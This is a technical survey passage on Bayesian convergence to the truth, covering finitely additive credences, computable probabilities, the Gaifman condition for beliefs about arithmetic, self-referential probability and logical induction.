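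That sense comes from topology. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite history can be extended to a longer finite history that no stream in the set begins with. A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists regard meager sets as small and call a set typical, or comeager, if the streams outside it form a meager set.

Suppose an agent wonders whether the stream will consist only of zeros from some point on. It gives half its credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the stream and divides the other half among all the streams that end in unbroken zeros, giving each a positive probability. There are only countably many such streams, so these beliefs can be countably additive. Whatever the agent has seen, a long enough run of zeros would raise its credence that the stream ends in zeros above 0.9, and a suitable run of mixed digits would then lower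 it below 0.1. So for any n, the streams on which this credence never exceeds 0.9 after step n form a nowhere dense set, and so do those on which it never falls below 0.1 after step n. On a typical stream, the agent's credence therefore swings back and forth forever, even though the agent is certain, by the convergence theorem, that this will not happen.

Belot concluded that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism because they forbid "a reasonable epistemological modesty". His argument depends on taking topologically typical streams seriously, which there is reason to doubt we should do. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that the streams in which the frequency of ones converges to 1/2 form a meager set. By the strong law of large numbers, anyone with countably additive beliefs who thinks a coin is fair gives this set probability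 1. On a topologically typical stream, the frequency of ones instead keeps returning to values near 0 and to values near 1, which hardly anyone would expect of a coin.

### Agents that doubt their own convergence

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, answers that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who don't require countable additivity. These Bayesians can allow an agent to doubt, even to an extreme degree, that it will converge to the truth. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, describe Elga's example of an agent considering the hypothesis that the frequency of ones converges to 0.9. The agent is certain that its credence in this hypothesis will converge to the wrong answer.

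One can produce such a belief with a coin that changes its bias at a step drawn from the fair lottery. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin that produces ones with chance 0.9 before the change and 0.1 after it, and probability 1/2 to a coin that does the reverse. At every finite time, it is certain that the change is still to come. So if 90 of the first 100 observations are ones, it becomes almost certain that the coin started at 0.9 and that the long-run frequency of ones will be 0.1. If the long-run frequency is in fact 0.9, the agent sees more and more ones and becomes ever more certain that it will be 0.1. The agent foresees this mistake from the beginning but never corrects it, because at every step it thinks the change is still to come.

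Nielsen and Stewart defend Elga's approach by asking whether Belot wants to require modesty or only permit it. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues took Belot's argument to forbid giving a meager set probability 1, and showed that this rule has unacceptable consequences. Nielsen and Stewart agree, since the rule would forbid believing that a coin is fair. On Nielsen and Stewart's reading, Belot needs only the premise that an agent may sometimes give positive probability to failure when failure is typical, just as de Finetti claimed only that an agent may regard the infinite lottery as fair.

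Finite additivity allows this very generally. Nielsen and Stewart prove that any predictions about cylinder events are compatible with giving every typical set probability 1. They also use an ultrafilter containing all typical sets to construct a belief that gives each of them probability 1. Mixing any other belief with this one gives positive probability to failure whenever failure is typical.

Gong and colleagues deny that such agents are modest. They call a stream deceptive for a hypothesis if the agent's credence converges to certainty of the wrong answer, as it does for the coin that changes its bias. An agent on a deceptive stream cannot tell its mistaken certainty from knowledge, and acts on it as it would on knowledge. The probability it initially gave to failure does not affect its later decisions. Gong and colleagues show that Nielsen and Stewart's ultrafilter mixtures have the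 same defect. If the mixture's other part is an ordinary belief about coin tosses, the agent gives positive probability to wildly swinging frequencies, but on every stream except one it ends up certain that they will not occur.

This criticism is convincing for agents that end up certain of a falsehood, but it does not apply to the agent stuck at 1/2, which becomes certain that "all ones" is false only if it sees a zero. According to Gong and colleagues, the version of Elga's example in Cisewski and colleagues' paper also leaves the agent at 1/2 whatever it observes. Finite additivity therefore permits genuine doubt about one's own convergence, but the agent in these cases avoids false certainty only because its observations never bear on the question.

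Elga also argues that dropping countable additivity doesn't make Bayesianism more open to the charge that it is too subjective. Countably additive agents can already disagree forever if they disagree about which events have probability 0. But if they agree about that, countable additivity guarantees merging, and the stuck agent shows that finite additivity does not. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) argues that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the idea that some hypotheses are forever beyond the reach of finite evidence, and he proposes a framework with nonstandard probabilities.

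### What an agent can keep

Guarantees about an agent's credences at a fixed date need the weakest assumptions. Savage's 1954 convergence theorem was a weak law, and Cisewski and colleagues note that it requires only finite additivity. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin's chance of heads being 0.5 and 1/2 to its being 0.6. After 1000 tosses, the agent's credence in the correct chance will be above 0.99 with probability of about 0.99. This calculation involves only the two hypotheses and the finitely many possible results of 1000 tosses, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's beliefs about endless sequences are countably additive. The hypotheses must assign different probabilities to finite data, and the stuck agent's hypotheses do not.

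Suppose that every finite history has positive probability. Nielsen proves that the agent's credence in every event, including events about the whole stream, is likely to be close to the truth at any sufficiently late date if and only if cylinder events can approximate every event as closely as one likes. Nielsen also points out that *Merging and testing opinions* proves merging under the same condition.

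Some merely finitely additive beliefs meet this condition. Consider a stream of ones with a single zero at step N. The agent believes that N was drawn with probability 1/2 from a distribution that gives each n probability 1/2ⁿ, and with probability 1/2 from an infinite lottery. Every value of N then has positive probability, so the agent can learn it by ordinary conditioning when the zero appears. If the lottery gives the even numbers a probability of 1/2, the agent's credence that N is even approaches 1/2 as the ones continue. The agent is certain that it will eventually learn whether N is even, but for any fixed date it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to not knowing by then.

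If the lottery comes from a free ultrafilter instead, it gives every set of numbers probability 0 or 1. Suppose the even numbers get probability 1. As the ones continue, the agent becomes almost certain that N is even, and it expects to be right. It converges to the truth about every event, both with probability one and by fixed dates, although its beliefs violate countable additivity. But it has to be certain, without any evidence, that a number from the lottery is even, which is the kind of arbitrary opinion that giving each ticket the same probability was supposed to avoid.

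*Merging and testing opinions* proves that such exceptions are plentiful. For every countably additive belief, there are uncountably many merely finitely additive ones that make the same predictions about cylinder events and still merge with every compatible belief. The paper also applies merging to testing experts. A tester asks an expert for probabilities and names in advance the finite histories that would discredit them. The test must be one that an honest expert expects to pass with high probability. If the expert may announce any beliefs that satisfy Savage's postulates, someone who knows nothing can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the observations are, by choosing an announcement at random. If the expert may announce only beliefs that merge, some test can expose an ignorant expert. The tester picks a stream and rejects the expert if the observations follow it for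 so long that the announced beliefs made this very unlikely.

The agent with the changing coin is nearly certain, for any late date, that its credence about the long-run frequency will then be close to the truth, yet it is also certain that its credence will end up at the wrong answer. Nielsen proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for an agent's credence to stay within any given margin of the truth from some step on, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The first is the approximation condition. The second is that the agent's beliefs are countably additive for one kind of union, taken over the possible times at which its credence in an event first exceeds a given level.

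Nielsen concludes that an agent that meets both conditions converges with probability one. But this conclusion depends on inferring certainty about all the margins at once from certainty about each one, and finite additivity doesn't justify that inference in general. Nielsen leaves open exactly which merely finitely additive beliefs converge with probability one.

When each observation has finitely many possible values, these difficulties disappear if the agent's predictions determine all its other beliefs. The stuck agent would then have to give "all ones" probability 1, and both theorems hold. Dubins and Savage let predictions determine the other beliefs in this way, and Purves and Sudderth extended their approach. When an observation can take infinitely many values, the predictions can be merely finitely additive. Nielsen cites work by Purves, Sudderth and Robert Chen on convergence with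 probability one in that setting.

### Which streams lead to the truth

Even under countable additivity, the convergence theorem doesn't identify the streams on which an agent will succeed. If the agent gives each stream probability 0, no stream leads it to the truth about every hypothesis. For example, an agent that believes the stream records tosses of a fair coin gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that the actual stream is not s, for any particular stream s. It would stay certain of this even if s were the actual stream. One can therefore identify the streams that lead to the truth only by limiting the hypotheses, for example to those that an algorithm can specify in a suitable way.

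Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, do this for agents whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, which counts a stream as random if it is typical, under a given probability, in every way that an algorithm can specify. An endless run of ones is not random for an agent that believes the coin is fair, because an algorithm can describe ever longer runs of ones whose probabilities shrink to 0 at a known rate. In a 2024 paper, they had proved that a computable agent is guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random streams.

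They use this result against several sceptical arguments about the convergence theorems. It improves on "with probability one" because it defines the streams that guarantee success without mentioning convergence. When the agent fails, the stream has a pattern that an algorithm could have specified and that the agent's initial beliefs made extremely unlikely. Glymour's and Earman's complaint still has some force, since a stream counts as random only relative to the agent's own initial beliefs. Someone who doubts those beliefs has no assurance that the actual stream will be random relative to them.

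The table below assumes that each observation has finitely many possible values and that every finite history has positive probability.

| Guarantee | Under finite additivity |
|---|---|
| Limit on a mixture's total expected prediction error | Holds if the true hypothesis has positive weight |
| Probable convergence by a fixed date to the correct one of finitely many coin biases | Holds |
| Merging of compatible agents' forecasts about cylinder events | Holds |
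| Merging of compatible agents' forecasts about all events | Needs cylinder events to approximate every event |
| Credence in any event probably close to the truth at each late date | Needs the same approximation condition |
| Credence in any event probably stays close to the truth from some step on | Needs the approximation condition and countable additivity for the times at which credence first exceeds a level |
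| Credence in any event converges to the truth with probability one | Can fail, and the exact condition is unknown |
| Strong law of large numbers for a coin | Can fail, but holds if step-by-step predictions determine all other beliefs |

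## Computable beliefs and beliefs about arithmetic

Huttegger and colleagues assumed that a computer can calculate an agent's probabilities, and used this to identify the streams that lead the agent to the truth. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) makes the same assumption and argues that real agents have no choice about countable additivity. People, animals and computers can compute no more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. If no Turing machine can compute merely finitely additive beliefs, it makes little sense to ask whether a real agent is permitted to have them.

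Lopez-Wild presents computability as a middle course in a debate about standards of rationality. No real agent can meet the standards for ideal agents, and the standards in theories of bounded rationality vary with each agent's memory and speed. A limit on what any program can compute applies equally to every real agent.

### Answering after finitely many facts

A program computes a number if, for every n, it can produce a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of that number. Programs can compute π in this sense, although its digits never end. To compute a probability function, a program must take a description of any event and compute the event's probability in the same way. But a set of integers may need an infinitely long description. Lopez-Wild handles such cases with a standard theory in which a machine reads an endless description and writes better and better approximations, without erasing anything.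 The machine has to write each approximation after reading only finitely many symbols, so two descriptions that begin in the same way get the same early answers. This makes every computable function continuous. Countable additivity is also a form of continuity, and Lopez-Wild concludes that no merely finitely additive probability is computable. The theorem covers every algebra whose events can be built from a countable list of basic events.

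Suppose a machine must compute the probabilities of the fair lottery. It reads a list of facts about a set: the set contains 1, it contains 2, it contains 3, and so on. If the list continues forever, the set contains every positive integer and has probability 1. At some point the machine must give an estimate that is off by less than 1/2. Say it does so after m facts. The estimate must be above 1/2, because the set could contain every positive integer. But the set could also contain nothing above m, in which case its probability is 0 and the estimate is off by more than 1/2. The same problem arises however many facts the machine reads before answering.

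A countably additive belief avoids this problem. If ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ, the numbers after m have a total probability of 1/2ᵐ. Once the machine has checked which of the first m numbers are in the set, it can therefore compute the set's probability to within 1/2ᵐ. In the fair lottery, the numbers after m have a total probability of 1, however large m is.

### A computable belief that is only finitely additive

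The argument depends on how sets are described to the machine. Suppose it assigns probabilities only to the finite sets of positive integers and their complements, which form an algebra. Each of these sets can be described by a finite list and a flag. The list 2, 5, 9 with the flag "finite" describes the set {2, 5, 9}, and the same list with the flag "complement" describes all other positive integers. If every finite set has probability 0 and every complement of a finite set has probability 1, a program can compute the probability of any set in the algebra by reading its flag. This rule is finitely additive, because two complements of finite sets always overlap, but like the fair lottery it isn't countably additive.

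Lopez-Wild's theorem covers this algebra, so the theorem is false as stated. The flag gives away the answer, but the theorem allows it, because it allows any description that a program can translate to and from a standard one, and the flagged list passes this test. The standard description of a set lists every true statement of the form "the set contains B" or "the set lies within B", where B is finite or the complement of a finite set. For the set of all integers, the list must include "the set contains every number above 1", and for a finite set it must include a statement that the set lies within some finite B. A machine can wait for an entry of either kind and then answer correctly. The list in the example with m facts leaves these entries out.

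The proof relies on the false claim that the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on converge to the set of all integers in the sense of closeness that these descriptions define. The claim is false because none of these sets contains every number above 1.

Programs can also compute richer beliefs of this kind. Any set built from remainder classes by adding or removing finitely many integers has a finite description, made up of a divisor, a list of remainders and a list of exceptions. Its density is the number of remainders divided by the divisor. A program can therefore compute beliefs about a fair lottery in which the even numbers have probability 1/2. It can also compute the beliefs of Dubins's agent and lose 0.48 in two trades by acting on them.

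### What remains of the argument

The theorem does hold for an agent with an opinion about every set of integers. The standard description of the even numbers never includes one of the telling entries. However many facts the description has listed, the set might still turn out to be finite or to have a finite complement, and any merely finitely additive probability gives clearly different values to some such pairs of sets.

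No real agent reads infinite descriptions, so it is more realistic to describe a set by a program that tests whether a number belongs to it. For any program p, consider the set of all positive integers n for which p is still running after n steps. Running p for n steps tests whether n is in the set. If p never halts, the set contains every positive integer, and its probability in the fair lottery is 1. If p halts, the set is finite and has probability 0. An agent that could estimate these probabilities to within less than 1/2 for every p could therefore tell which programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

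The same argument applies whenever the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to less than 1, because the set's probability is at most that sum if p halts and 1 if it doesn't. If each number n instead has probability 1/2ⁿ, running p for m steps gives the set's probability to within 1/2ᵐ. So an agent that must be able to estimate the probability of any set of integers for which it has a test needs countably additive beliefs about the integers.

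This is a good reason for countable additivity in a general-purpose system whose designer can't predict which events it will have to consider. But it doesn't establish Lopez-Wild's conclusion that every agent with coherent, computable beliefs must be countably additive, because an agent can have opinions about a narrower range of events, and de Finetti allowed it to leave the others without a probability. Lopez-Wild also relies on the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, which may excuse more than violations of countable additivity. Lopez-Wild cites a 2019 proof by Ackerman, Freer and Roy that conditional probabilities are not always computable, so by the same principle an agent would not always be obliged to conditionalise.

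### The Gaifman condition

For an agent that reasons about arithmetic, computability counts against the counterpart of countable additivity. Such an agent gives probabilities to sentences built from numbers, addition, multiplication, "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". The counterpart is the Gaifman condition, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964. For every property F, it requires

P(some number has F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)), as n grows.

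Equivalently, the probability that all numbers have F must be the limit of the probabilities that 0, 1, …, n all have it.

An agent needs this condition to learn general laws from examples. If the condition holds and the agent gives "all numbers have F" a positive probability, its credence in this law converges to 1 as it checks more numbers and finds that each has F. If the condition fails, the credence levels off below 1, as it does for the agent stuck at 1/2 about "all ones".

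Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, looked for a prior that would let an AI system learn every such law. In their example, an agent thinks each raven has an independent 1/2 chance of being black. After seeing a thousand black ravens, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2, and it is certain that some raven isn't black. A prior that treats individual cases sensibly can therefore make a general law impossible to learn, so the law needs a positive probability from the start.

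Hutter and colleagues build a prior from possible worlds in which every true "some" claim has an example that the language can name. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one such world, choose a world for each, and give the i-th world the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The resulting prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every sentence on the list a positive probability, so the agent can learn every law that holds in some world of this kind. But no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list, so they call the agent in their worked example fictitious.

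### Certainty about every truth

The Gaifman condition is even more demanding in arithmetic. Hilary Putnam had asked for an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two aims conflict. Suppose an agent has finitely additive beliefs and is certain of everything that follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. If it also satisfies the Gaifman condition, it must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

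The proof starts with claims that a finite calculation can settle, such as "91 is prime". The axioms prove or refute each of these, so the agent is certain of the right answer. The next step covers claims that some number has F, where a calculation can settle whether any given number has F. If such a claim is true, some number k has F, and the agent is certain of F(k) and therefore of the claim. If the claim is false, F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on all have probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of them. By the Gaifman condition, the claim then has probability 0 too. "All numbers have F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so the agent is also right about claims of this form. The same reasoning covers an F that itself contains "some" or "all", and finitely many repetitions are enough for any sentence.

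Such an agent is certain of the right answer about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without needing a proof. Its beliefs are neither computable by any program nor definable in arithmetic. A belief function is definable if some formula of arithmetic picks out, for every sentence and every n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. Formulas can only refer to numbers, so each sentence gets a code number. Every computable function is definable, and so are many that no program can compute, such as the one that specifies which programs halt. If the agent's beliefs were definable, the formula for "sentence number x has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can define truth in arithmetic, because such a formula would let us construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula classifies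 it as untrue.

Mercier and colleagues also claim that the Gaifman condition follows if every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers, but a fair lottery is a counterexample. Suppose the agent is certain of every truth about the ordinary numbers and believes that a fair lottery picked a winner from among them. Its beliefs are finitely additive, and every world it considers contains only ordinary numbers. Yet it gives probability 1 to "some number is the winner" and probability 0 to "the winner is at most n" for every n. They wrongly assume in their proof that finitely additive beliefs about such worlds are always countably additive. This mistake does not affect the result about definability, since the beliefs of an agent that is certain of every truth about the ordinary numbers would already define truth.

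Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem in 1982 and proposed calling beliefs definable if the probabilities of finite observations are definable, because the Gaifman condition then determines all the other probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor works in a similar way. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language. The objection is fair if the agent has to use its opinions about general laws, since no program can compute all of those opinions from the observations.

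### Beliefs that follow proofs

Mercier and colleagues instead propose replacing truth with provability and dropping the Gaifman condition. The agent must give probability 1 to every sentence that the axioms prove. If the axioms prove two sentences incompatible, the agent's probability for their disjunction must equal the sum of their probabilities. One can construct such beliefs by going through all sentences in a fixed order and accepting each one, or accepting its negation if the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others 0. Averaging several of these functions, which start from different assumptions about the observations, gives less extreme probabilities that change with evidence.

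A program can compute these beliefs only in the limit. It accepts a sentence provisionally and revises its decision if it later finds a refutation. Each answer eventually stops changing, but the program can't determine when it has. Mercier and colleagues consider this of little use to finite beings, for whom falling just short of computability is as bad as falling far short.

They also prove that one cannot do better. If a program could compute such beliefs to any desired precision, it could go through the sentences in order and mark each one true or false, keeping the joint probability of its answers above 0. At least one answer always does this, and a precise enough approximation would identify one. The program would end up with a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything the axioms prove, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Approximating every probability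 from below wouldn't be easier, because a lower bound on the probability of a sentence's negation gives an upper bound on the probability of the sentence.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that limit-computable beliefs that satisfy the Gaifman condition for simple claims still violate it for some more complex ones. They worked out the result at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced it. Suppose a program keeps revising its probabilities so that they converge to coherent limits, and the limit is 1 for every true claim that all numbers have some checkable property. Then some true claims of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is checkable, have limits as close to 0 as one likes.

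If a claim of this form is false, then for some particular x, no y works. That is itself a true "all" claim, so its limit is 1 and the original claim's limit is 0. If every true claim of this form had a limit above, say, 1/100, the program's probabilities would eventually separate the true claims from the false ones. Computability theory shows that no program can do this, even in the limit, so some true claim has a limit of 1/100 or less. For each particular x in that claim, a calculation can confirm that some y works, so the limit for that x is 1. The Gaifman condition therefore requires a limit of 1 for the whole claim, but the actual limit can be almost 0.

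### A probability that describes itself

Tarski's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that reasons about its own beliefs. In a 2013 draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-authors tried to avoid the problem by allowing the agent slight uncertainty about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that the probability lies in that range. They proved that coherent beliefs with this property exist.

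These beliefs violate the Gaifman condition. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's probability for G is below 1/2. By the reflection principle, if that probability were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that it is, and so certain of G. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The reflection principle then implies that, for every n, the agent is certain that this probability is within 1/n of 1/2. But because it gives G probability 1/2, it also gives probability 1/2 to the claim that its probability for G is below 1/2. So for each n, "the probability is at least 1/n below 1/2" has probability 0, but "for some n, it is at least 1/n below 1/2" has probability 1/2. The agent's beliefs about itself are consistent only because it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that its probability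 for G is below 1/2 by less than any fraction it can name.

### Logical induction

Neither this construction nor that of Hutter and colleagues gives a method that a program can run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a program can run, which assigns probabilities to all sentences and improves them over time, while a slower process produces proofs. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This weakens de Finetti's requirement that no set of bets should guarantee a loss, because a logical inductor may lose to some traders for a while as it learns from them.

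Logical inductors often discover patterns long before they can prove them. For example, if no efficient method predicts late digits of π, they learn to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience (2017)* explains that the price of each sentence converges because otherwise a trader could profit without limit from its movements. The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, and are never 0 or 1 for a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm is too slow for practical use.

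That last property, called non-dogmatism, conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Suppose the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic and that they prove nothing false. Then some program p never halts, but the axioms don't prove this. Otherwise, one could decide whether any given program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never will. The axioms don't prove that p halts either, because that is false. So the limiting probability of "p never halts" lies strictly between 0 and 1. But for every n, the axioms prove that p is still running after n steps, since a proof can reproduce the calculation. Each of these claims has a limiting probability of 1, and so does every finite conjunction of them. The Gaifman condition therefore requires "p never halts" to have a limiting probability of 1 too.

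The result of Mercier and colleagues leads to the same conclusion without relying on non-dogmatism. No definable beliefs can both satisfy the Gaifman condition and include certainty of all theorems. The limits of a logical inductor are definable, because a program computes the prices that converge to them, so changing the inductor's algorithm could not make its limits satisfy the condition for all sentences.

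A trader can't exploit this failure. Suppose p never halts, but no proof will ever show this, and the price of "p halts" settles at 0.3. A trader who sells a share receives 0.3 and will never have to pay anything out, but can never count the 0.3 as profit. The definition of a logical inductor values a trader's holdings in every way that is consistent with the proofs so far, and in some of these the trader still owes 1.

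### Numbers above every ordinary number

An agent can be certain for every n that p runs for more than n steps, but still think that p might halt, because there are possible worlds, or models, that satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain additional numbers. We can show that such models exist by adding to the language a name c and the axioms "c is above 0", "c is above 1", "c is above 2" and so on. Any finite number of these axioms are true if c is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness property of first-order logic, all of them can be true together with the Peano axioms. In such a model, c is a non-standard number, greater than every ordinary one.

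Hutter and colleagues give an example for a weaker theory that has only zero and adding 1. In one model of this theory, every ordinary number has property B, but one non-standard number lacks it. An agent that is certain of this model gives probability 1 to "n has B" for every ordinary n, and probability 0 to "all numbers have B". They also prove that a coherent probability satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives probability 0 to the models in which a claim of the form "some number has this property" is true but no nameable number has the property.

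An agent whose limiting probability for "p halts" is 0.3 therefore assigns probability 0.3 to models in which p halts after a non-standard number of steps. Its beliefs about the set of all models are countably additive, for the same reason that beliefs about cylinder events are. The non-standard numbers account for the missing probability, as points at infinity can in the fair lottery. They also explain the agent's odd doubt about its own probability for G, which differs from 1/2 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n.

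The constructions lead to different beliefs about p:

| Beliefs | p halts within n steps | p halts at some time | Can a program compute them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of all theorems and satisfying the Gaifman condition | 0 | 0 | No, and no formula of arithmetic defines them |
| Accepting each sentence unless something refutes it | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the order of the sentences | Only in the limit |
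| Limit of a logical inductor | 0 | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Only in the limit |

The second row is the most worrying because the agent can become certain that a program p that never halts will halt. This happens if "p halts" is the first sentence in the order, since nothing refutes it. The logical inductor at least remains uncertain.

That uncertainty makes no difference to an agent that discounts future rewards, because the agent gives probability 0 to p halting by any particular time. But if the agent cares whether p *ever* halts, it will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 when p halts, and the ticket will never pay out. Like the agent stuck at 1/2, it learns nothing from watching p run.

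Whether this is a fault depends on the program. Suppose p searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so it seems reasonable for an agent that relies on proofs to keep some doubt that they are. Strangely, the agent is certain, for every length one can name, that no proof of that length leads to a contradiction, yet it gives probability 0.3 to some proof leading to one.
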